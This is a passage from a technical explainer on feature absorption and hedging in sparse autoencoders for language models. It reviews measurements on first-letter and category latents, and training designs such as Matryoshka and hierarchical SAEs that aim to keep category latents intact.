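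Features in a real model vary in strength, and a single latent can only write its two directions in a fixed ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent fired weakly instead of switching off completely:

| True strength of parent | True strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
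| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. The numbers are consistent with a child latent that always supplies the parent direction at a strength of about 0.78, while the parent latent supplies the rest. When the parent's true strength is 0.75, the child latent already supplies enough, so the parent latent stays off.

Partial absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, where this was true of 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Many names also sometimes appear without their usual category. "Paris" usually refers to the city, but it's also the first name of Paris Hilton and the name of a Trojan prince.

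A cutoff that discards weak firings can make an entity latent look more selective, but it can also make a partially absorbed category latent look inactive. At a cutoff of 0.3, the parent's latent in the table would count as inactive in all three rows where the child is present.

### The word "short"

The best-documented case in a language model involves spelling. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at that word and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

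In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe detected the S in "short" and the model could spell the word. Another latent, which fires on variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead.

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the value for the S latent. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

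To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated each active latent and measured the change in the score for the letter S relative to the average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent's decoder and ablated what was left, the large effect disappeared. The latent therefore mattered here because of the letter direction it carried, not because of anything else about the word "short".

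This kind of test could settle whether the "German" part of the Einstein latent acts as an attribute. The result for "short" is clear, but it comes from one latent in one dictionary.

Absorption may also explain why editing a category latent works on some members and not on others. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and giving the latent for a new letter its usual strength. In the best dictionaries this often worked, but the edit changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. If absorption had already turned off the true letter's latent on a word, setting that latent to zero would do nothing.

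### How researchers measure absorption

A missed word isn't necessarily a case of absorption, because the latent's threshold might simply be too high. Chanin and colleagues therefore look for another latent that has taken over. For each letter, their metric works as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. The search starts with the best single latent and adds another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so a letter that has split into upper-case and lower-case latents keeps both.
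2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words beginning with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 100 of those pass the last step. The absorption rate is then 10%, and the other 50 misses (5%) are of some other kind.

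Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect a range of other values to work equally well. The cosine threshold is lenient. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and about one random direction in nine of that size would pass, so the ablation test has to do most of the filtering.

The metric counts absorption only when the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and cases where two or three latents together replace the main ones. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablating anything at the word has little effect. For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues think their rates are probably too low. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the metric reports absorption where there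 is none, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the metric for their benchmark after finding cases by hand that the original missed. An outline of such changes in Chanin and colleagues' paper replaces the ablation test with a measure of how much of the probe's reading each latent supplies:

share supplied by latent i = fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · q) / (x · q)

Here q is the probe's direction. If the city latent supplied 20% of the "city" reading at Paris and the Paris latent supplied 70%, this would count as partial absorption even though both latents fire. *Feature Hedging* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes a separate score for such cases. The adapted metric works in every layer and allows several replacement latents, but it no longer shows that the model uses the information they carry. Its reliability is also unknown. Chanin's later check of the benchmarks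 left it out because it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't score a dictionary's overall quality.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every set of dictionaries they tested. They tested several hundred dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including both TopK dictionaries and ones with a sparsity penalty. Average absorption rates for Gemma reached about 35% and varied widely between letters. Rates were higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token.

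Both trends fit the derivation. A larger dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of avoiding each firing. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends in Gemma 2 2B with their adapted metric. Scores worsened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one nested design, and improved as more latents were active.

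However, allowing more active latents reduces precision. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in very sparse dictionaries, and the reverse in less sparse ones. No dictionary performed as well as the probes. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and about 50–100 in the second half.

The trend with sparsity may not be general. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the first-letter test on GPT-2 small dictionaries of 24,576 latents. In BatchTopK dictionaries, full absorption rose from 15% to 28% as L0 went from 60 to 240, the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues found. In TopK dictionaries, it fell from 22% to 18%. The model, layer, dictionaries and version of the metric all differ between the studies, so it's hard to say which difference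 explains the conflicting results. Dictionary size had no consistent effect either. As it increased from 12,288 to 49,152 latents at an L0 of 60, full absorption rose from 17% to 26% in TopK dictionaries but changed little in BatchTopK dictionaries.

A very small dictionary avoids absorption by having no specific latents, but it can mix features in another way. Shi and colleagues describe this as hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. Suppose there is room for a city latent but not for a Paris latent, and the city latent always fires at strength 1. If it writes c + hp, the average squared error is

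p₁₀h² + p₁₁(1 − h)²

which is smallest at h = p₁₁/(p₁₀ + p₁₁). With the earlier figures, h is 0.1, so the latent would write a tenth of the Paris direction at every city. The latent would fire on all cities, but its direction would no longer be purely "city".

### From first letters to categories

All of these measurements in language models concern spelling. First letters are convenient to test because every word has exactly one. Category membership is less clear-cut, and the model has to learn it from text. Absorption of "starts with S" therefore makes absorption of "city" plausible but doesn't establish it.

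Dalili and Mahdavi provide the closest evidence on meaning. They extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family had between 4 and 16 members, taken from ordinary text. For each family, they trained a probe to recognise its members in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and found the main latents. They counted full absorption when all the main latents were off and one other latent supplied at least 40% of the probe's reading. Their mean score also includes partial absorption, by measuring how much of the reading other latents supply. For standard dictionaries of 24,576 latents, they found:

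| Score and dictionary | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, TopK | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| Full absorption, BatchTopK | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| Mean absorption, TopK | 49% | 53% | 54% |
| Mean absorption, BatchTopK | 49% | 55% | 66% |

At an L0 of 120, full absorption was only slightly more common for families than for first letters, but the mean score was more than twice as high. Partial absorption may therefore be the more common problem for categories. The figures are noisy, though. Across three training runs, the TopK scores at this L0 had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for full absorption and 18 for the mean.

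These results show that the main latents for a family of concepts often leave out members that a probe can recognise. They are weaker evidence about names in particular, because the published scores are averages over all ten families. The results for countries and US cities could be much better or worse than those for colours. The test also has no ablation step, so it doesn't show that the model uses the family direction carried by the other latents.

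Some of the absorption score could come from ordinary splitting. The first-letter version of the test allows at most ten main latents. If a dictionary had a separate latent for each of 16 countries but none for countries in general, the same limit would leave at least six countries without a main latent. The test could count those countries as absorbed even though the dictionary has no general country latent that could fail to fire on them.

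Some latents covered much of a family but responded differently to different members, so splitting into single members can't be the whole explanation. In a related experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi selected up to six latents per family that each fired on at least half of the family's occurrences. A classifier using only these latents correctly identified which member was present 69% of the time in the best of the standard designs. Latents that responded equally to every member would have given the classifier no information about which one was present.

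### What HiPACE means by absorption

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also study absorption of meaning, but they define it as almost the reverse effect, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. A dictionary might then keep "fruit" and lose "apple", "banana" and "pear".

Their theory gives each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each active latent costs λ. When k children are present at once, the dictionary can represent them in two ways:

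- With one latent per child, there is no error and the cost is λk.
- With the parent latent alone, the cost is λ plus a squared error of α²k.

Using the parent alone gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5 and three children present (k = 3), the threshold is 0.375.

At the last token of a name there is usually only one child, so k is 1. The loss is then λ with the child's latent and λ + α² with the parent's, which is always more. The collapse that HiPACE predicts should therefore not happen at a single name. The lowest loss there comes from a child latent with the direction v + αrᵢ. Chanin and colleagues call this arrangement absorption, since the child's latent also writes the parent's direction.

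Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For each family, they compared how closely the dictionary's decoder directions matched the parent and the children, and checked whether the difference followed the order the theory predicts. On families they hadn't used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, after allowing for family size. Families with randomly chosen children didn't reproduce these correlations.

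They had first registered a test that scored individual examples, but family size dominated its results. The new measure is therefore a second attempt, though the check on unseen families makes it more convincing. It measures how the dictionary's directions are arranged, not whether a latent for fruit fires on "apple", so it can't give an absorption rate as Chanin and colleagues define it.

In an experiment more relevant to names, they added a family's parent direction to the residual stream in layer 6, which made words for the category more likely. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect. If the direction for "apple" promotes "fruit" as much as the direction for "fruit" does, a latent for "apple" could supply the category by itself.

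### Evidence from names

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the closest published example on names in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a four-layer model of simple children's stories. In the dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. The dictionary of 1,000 had a similar latent for female words, but it did not fire on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

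This is what absorption should look like as a dictionary grows, but it is a single example, and Bussmann and colleagues don't measure how often it happens. Many characters also share the first name "Lily", so its latent probably responds to the word rather than to one particular person.

In Claude 3 Sonnet's 34-million-latent dictionary, the Golden Gate Bridge has its own latent, but the latent for landmarks still fires on "Bridge" and ranks fifth, so absorption there is partial at most. Comparing how strongly the landmark latent fires on this bridge and on landmarks without their own latents would show whether any absorption occurred.

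### Whether famous members go missing first

The derivation suggests that a category latent should lose its most famous members first, but no published study appears to have tested this inference.

Only an entity with its own latent can absorb a category, and dictionaries tend to have latents for the entities that appear most often. A rarely mentioned village probably has no latent of its own, so the dictionary would have to represent its name with shared latents, including one for towns or villages if it exists. The saving from absorption is also proportional to p₁₁, the share of tokens that name the entity. If Paris appears 100 times as often as a smaller city, absorbing "city" at Paris saves 100 times as much. As a dictionary grows, the gaps in where its "city" latent fires should therefore start with the best-known cities and spread to less famous ones.

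If this is right, recall will depend heavily on whether a study counts distinct names or mentions. Suppose a list has 100 cities, and the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the latents for the ten most common cities have absorbed the category, the city latent fires on 90% of the names. But those ten cities account for about 56% of mentions, so the city latent fires on only about 44% of mentions in running text.

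Real dictionaries might not follow this order. A famous name appears in many kinds of text, which could make the strength of its category vary more and leave absorption partial. Famous names can also have several meanings, as "Paris" does, which weakens the link between the name and the category. First-letter studies offer little guidance, because "short" is a common word but Chanin and colleagues describe the missed words as seemingly arbitrary.

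The category latent may also fail to fire on obscure cities, for a different reason. If the model has learned little about a town, it may represent "city" too weakly there for the latent to pass its threshold. Recall might then be highest for moderately well-known cities and lower for both famous and obscure ones. A probe for the category would help to separate the two explanations. At a famous city with absorption, the probe should detect the category clearly while the category latent is weak or off, whereas at an obscure town both the probe's signal and the latent should be weak.

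A direct test would rank cities by how often they appear in text and record, for each city's name, how strongly the city latent fires, what the probe outputs and which entity latents fire. The test would be repeated on dictionaries of several sizes trained on the same layer, with several training runs at each size, to show whether the city latent stops firing on a city when that city gains its own latent.

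### Whether a gap is an error

The gap is a failure only if the model represents "city" the same way at every city, and it might not. An early layer might have a unit that recognises Paris and writes one vector containing everything the model knows about it, including that it is a city. A Paris latent that carries the category would then describe that layer accurately, because the model would never add "city" to Paris in a separate step. This is a realistic possibility because Qwen2.5-7B has single neurons that affect many facts about one entity.

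Shi and colleagues make a similar point about latents that merge correlated features. If the model also merges those features, the dictionary may describe the model correctly while differing from a researcher's list of features. Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed treating concepts as sets of examples, which goes further because any set of inputs on which a latent fires counts as a concept. On this view, a latent that fires on cities other than Paris has no gap, and the label "city" is a poor match for it.

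The experiments on "short" partly address this objection. Chanin and colleagues tested their probes on words left out of the training data, so the "starts with S" direction generalised beyond memorised words. The ablations showed that the model's answer for "short" depended on that direction. Later layers therefore seem to use a feature that "short" shares with other words beginning with S, and a latent interpreted as representing this feature should fire on "short".

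The evidence and the objection could both be right, because the evidence concerns how later layers read the direction and the objection concerns how earlier layers write it. A unit specific to Paris might write the city direction, and later layers might read that direction in the same way for every city. The missing city latent would then be an error in an SAE, but a single Paris latent could be the better description in a transcoder, which describes only what one layer adds.

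The evidence for a shared category direction is weaker for names than for letters. In the Qwen3-8B category swaps, directions learned from some entities often worked on others, which suggests that many entities share them, but the swaps also changed many other facts. Dalili and Mahdavi's probes could detect families such as countries, but without ablations this doesn't show that GPT-2 uses this information.

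In the toy model, the parent and child were separate features by construction, and the SAE merged them anyway because that lowered its loss. We would therefore expect the city latent to be silent on Paris whether or not the model handles Paris specially, so the gap alone can't show which is true.

Repeating the "short" experiment on a name would be more informative. A researcher could train a city probe without using Paris, remove the probe's direction from the Paris latent's output, and ask the model what kind of place Paris is and which river runs through it. If only the first answer got worse, the Paris latent would carry a category that the model uses separately from its other facts about the city. If both got worse, or neither did, the case for calling the gap an error would be much weaker.

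## Dictionaries designed to keep category latents intact

Absorption lowers the training loss because a Paris latent can also encode that Paris is a city, so one latent fires instead of two. Several newer designs change the training to remove this advantage. In the most widely tested one, part of the dictionary has to reconstruct Paris without the Paris latent. In others, the Paris latent can fire only when the city latent does, or the loss penalises latents that write similar directions.

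### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, so must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size m:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Some versions also add a sparsity penalty at each size.

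Take the earlier pair, where the vector is c + p at Paris and c at any other city, and suppose the inner dictionary has the city latent but not the Paris latent. Without absorption, the inner dictionary rebuilds c at Paris and misses only p, an error of 1. With full absorption, the city latent is off, so the inner dictionary rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1, each mention of Paris costs:

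| Part of the loss | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary, error | 0 | 0 |
| Whole dictionary, penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Inner dictionary, error | 1 | 2 |
| Inner dictionary, penalty | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.30 | 2.14 |

Only the first two rows apply to an ordinary dictionary, so absorption gives the lower total. In the nested dictionary, full absorption gives a much higher total than none, but a small amount remains because the total is lowest when the Paris latent carries about a tenth of the city direction.

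This only works if the entity latent and the category latent are at different levels. Training tends to put general latents in the inner dictionary because they reduce the error on many tokens. But the latent for a very frequently mentioned entity could end up there too, and then nothing would prevent it from absorbing the category latent.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary's absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Using ten levels instead of five reduced absorption slightly more but made the reconstructions and the latents' explanations worse.

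They also trained a nested dictionary of 25,000 latents on the small model trained on children's stories. Its latent for female names had no gaps, even though Lily and Sue had their own latents. This is the closest published result to a category latent for names, but it is a single example.

The nested design also seems to reduce the mixing of properties in one latent. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK, so the nested latents share less with one another. But the two designs separated an entity's attributes about equally well, differing by only about 0.01 in the larger comparison on the city and laureate swaps.

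### Feature hedging

The inner dictionary still has an error of 1 at Paris, and the city latent can reduce it by writing a little of the Paris direction at every city. This is feature hedging, which also affects small ordinary dictionaries. In a nested dictionary, the outer level limits it, because the extra bit of Paris is an error at Lyon that the Paris latent can't subtract. Suppose the city latent always fires at strength 1 and writes c + hp, and the inner error has a weight of β relative to the error of the whole dictionary. The loss is lowest when

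h = βp₁₁ / (βp₁₁ + (1 + β)p₁₀)

where p₁₁ is again the share of tokens that name Paris and p₁₀ the share that name another city. With the earlier figures of 1% and 9%, h is about 0.05 at equal weights and 0.02 at β = 0.25. The amounts are small, but the same thing happens for London and Tokyo. The latent's direction would then be "city" plus a blend of the most mentioned cities, and steering with it could push the model slightly towards those cities.

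*Feature Hedging* isolates the effect with a one-latent dictionary and a child feature that is present in a fifth of its parent's occurrences. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child occurs only with the parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for the first included a negative component of the second. This may matter for names, since a token that names Paris rarely names Tokyo as well.

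Hedging gets worse as a dictionary shrinks, whereas absorption tends to get worse as it grows. Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder, while hedging changes both.

*Feature Hedging* uses this difference to measure hedging in real dictionaries. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how much farther the old decoder directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. In one case, a new latent for CSS style sheets took over part of an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to them. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and some remained at 65,536. The innermost level in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment has 2,048 latents, which is well within the range where hedging was far worse.

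One remedy is to give the inner levels less weight, which β does in the formula. *Feature Hedging* tested this on a five-level dictionary, multiplying the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. With a factor of about 0.75, the latents separated concepts more cleanly on several tests than those of an ordinary dictionary or an equally weighted nested one, and absorption stayed low.

No single weight suits every child, though. In a toy model with three children with very different frequencies, even the best compromise weight left a parent latent that hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. If that holds for names, a nested dictionary's city latent might fire too strongly on Paris and too weakly on a minor city that has its own latent. This is the reverse of the order expected in an ordinary dictionary.

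### Child latents that need their parent

A more direct approach is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 child latents. The encoder picks the k strongest general latents, then activates at most one child for each. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the "dog" direction plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

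If the Paris latent is a child of the city latent, turning off the city latent also turns off the Paris latent, and the dictionary loses the whole vector c + p. The Paris latent therefore can't fully absorb the city latent. Absorption also wouldn't free up one of the k places, because only general latents count towards k.

Partial absorption is still possible. The city latent could fire at 0.1 while the Paris latent contributes p + 0.9c, and their sum would still be c + p. Muchane and colleagues add the error of the general latents alone to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. In this example, partial absorption therefore raises the loss by 0.08 at each mention of Paris, which is a fairly weak penalty.

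The design was trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. Despite its hierarchy, it reconstructed these vectors better than a TopK dictionary did. One general latent fires on marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and has child latents for divorce and engagement.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two levels and learns during training which latent belongs under which. A child's firing strength is set to zero whenever its parent is off, and each level must reduce the error left by the levels above it, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, absorption was close to that of a Matryoshka SAE and lower than that of a TopK dictionary, and reconstruction was better than with either. However, more latents are dead, because a child gets little training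 if its parent rarely fires. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by periodically moving dead children to parents that fire more often or reconstruct poorly.

A latent in a Tree SAE has only one parent, but named entities usually belong to several categories. Placing Paris under "city" guarantees that the city latent fires on it, but the Paris latent could still absorb "capital".

Cao and colleagues also show that two latents can fire together without one being the parent of the other. One of their latents fires on words for times, such as "today" and "morning", and also weakly on political words. By co-firing alone, it counts as a parent of a latent for words such as "Republican". As an additional test, they train a probe for the child concept and require both latents' decoder directions to line up with the probe.

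The two tests together could help identify absorption. Suppose a probe for Paris finds the direction c + p. An absorbed city latent still writes c, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe, so it passes the direction test. It fails the co-firing test because it doesn't fire on Paris. A latent that fires on Paris by accident should pass the co-firing test but fail the direction test.

### A penalty on overlapping latents

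Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, leave the dictionary's structure alone and add a term to the loss. The term compares each latent i with the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar to its own:

penalty = ρ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared firing strengths over a batch of tokens. Suppose a batch mentions cities 100 times, ten of them Paris, and all decoder directions have length 1:

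| Quantity | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all firing strengths | 110 | 104 |
| ‖z‖ for the city latent | 10 | 9.5 |
| ‖z‖ for the Paris latent | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Cosine ρ | 0 | 0.71 |
| Penalty | 0 | 7.0 |

The ordinary sparsity penalty uses the first row and so favours absorption, while the new term favours keeping the latents separate. Jin and colleagues emphasise the sum ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖, but in this example it only rises from 13.2 to 14.0, and nearly all of the penalty comes from the cosine. The sum alone would favour slight absorption here, because it is lowest when the Paris latent supplies a quarter of the city direction at Paris.

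The results also suggest that the cosine does most of the work. Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token. They included OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions without considering firing strengths. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged:

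| Design | Absorption rate | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

OrtSAE achieves most of C²R's improvement, and their confidence intervals overlap. Matryoshka has the lowest absorption rate and loses only about 0.002 on the prediction score. When Jin and colleagues doubled the weight of their penalty, absorption fell to 0.043, still above Matryoshka's rate, but the prediction score dropped to 0.952. C²R is therefore the better choice if no loss in reconstruction is acceptable, and Matryoshka if low absorption matters more.

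In layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 with BatchTopK to 0.041 with C²R and 0.035 with Matryoshka. In the same layer of Qwen3-8B, the BatchTopK rate was only 0.007, so there was little absorption to reduce. All these rates are for first-letter features. C²R brought no clear gain on the city and laureate swaps.

The penalty compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour, which may be a limitation for names. Suppose the Paris latent is an equal mix of four category directions and one direction of its own. Its cosine is 0.45 with each category latent, but 0.6 with a London latent built the same way that shares three of the four categories. The penalty would therefore compare Paris with London and not with "city". Pushing the Paris and London latents apart might still reduce absorption, but less directly.

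### Whether the hierarchies are meaningful

A dictionary can score well on absorption and still group its latents in ways that make no sense. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a good hierarchy requires. Its latents should be interpretable, children should be more specific than their parents, and children of the same parent should be related in meaning. Four further requirements concern firing, here applied to cities:

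| Requirement | What it means for "city" and "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Activation implication | If the Paris latent fires, so does the city latent |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the city latent is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When the city latent fires, a latent for some particular city often does too |
| Conditional correlation | The city latent fires more strongly when the latents for particular cities do |

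Hard absorption breaks the first requirement because the parent latent is off while the child latent is on. In soft absorption both fire, but the parent weakens as the child strengthens, which breaks the second and fourth requirements. Soft absorption resembles the partial absorption in the earlier toy models.

Grandien and colleagues tested six designs with about 6,100 latents each. They used images rather than names or other text, and recorded activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from Gemma 4 E2B. For most designs they had to infer the hierarchy, so they counted one latent as another's parent if it was active for at least 90% of the child's firing, weighted by strength. A badly absorbed pair would fail this threshold and drop out of the analysis, so the study is better evidence about soft absorption than about how common hard absorption is.

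In the ordinary TopK dictionary for CLIP, about a third of the latents fitted into a hierarchy, and the groupings were mostly sensible. But parents and children fired with inconsistent strengths, and parents often fired without any of their children. The Matryoshka design that Bussmann and colleagues use, which nests dictionary sizes, had less hard absorption, but its children were not reliably more specific than their parents. Another Matryoshka design, which nests levels of sparsity instead, produced deeper hierarchies and more consistent firing. Both Matryoshka designs remained prone to soft absorption.

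The design with a small dictionary under each general latent did worst on meaning. Parents and children fired together, as its structure requires, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents, and parent and child strengths were poorly correlated. The contrast with the readable marriage example from Muchane and colleagues could come from using images, from the smaller dictionary (only 361 general latents), or because a published example is not a random sample.

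Some of the inferred groups were also based on a shared word rather than a shared meaning. In the CLIP dictionary, a surface-form latent for "pool" had child latents for swimming pools and for billiards, probably because CLIP learned from images paired with captions.

The requirements on strength are harder to justify for names. If the model writes "city" at strength 1 and the direction specific to Paris at strength 5, a perfect dictionary would violate activation dominance. If "city" always has the same strength, the Paris latent's strength can't correlate with it. Grandien and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a picture in which an egg is more obvious than the chicken it belongs to. For names, such exceptions could be typical, so anyone who finds a low score would need to check it against a probe before attributing it to soft absorption.

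### Working with an ordinary dictionary

Most ready-made dictionaries use none of these designs. Someone studying a particular name may be unable to train a new dictionary, but they can still detect much of the problem.

It helps to run the name through dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. Bussmann and colleagues say the usual advice is to train and evaluate a range of sizes, though this takes substantial resources. Google's Gemma Scope collection includes several sizes for some layers. If a city latent fires on Paris in a small dictionary but not in a larger one that has a Paris latent, absorption is the likely cause. The small dictionary's latent is then useful for detecting the category, but hedging makes its direction a poorer choice for steering.

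A second training run at each size would help rule out the random seed as the cause. Nested dictionaries need this check too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across runs or levels of sparsity.

The next check is a probe for the category, trained on other cities and on names that are not cities, with Paris left out. Comparing the probe with the latents at "Paris" separates several explanations:

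| Probe | City latent | Other active latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "city" | Fires normally | Any | The category latent works for this name |
| Detects "city" | Off or weak | One writes much of the probe's direction | Absorption |
| Detects "city" | Off or weak | None writes much of it | The threshold is too high, or the information is spread out or in the reconstruction error |
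| Does not detect it | Off | None writes much of it | The model represents the category weakly here, or the probe generalises badly |

Without a probe, a category latent's failure to fire is weak evidence that a name falls outside the category. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of city names and 1% of other names, and a given name has a 50% chance of being a city. If the latent fires, that chance rises to 98%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 29%. Recall may be much lower for famous names that have latents of their own. If recall were 10%, the chance would fall only to 48% when the latent didn't fire.

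Ablating the city latent at "Paris" is equally uninformative if the latent was already off. Removing the probe's direction from the activation vector is a better test because it removes the "city" information along that direction, whichever latent carried it.
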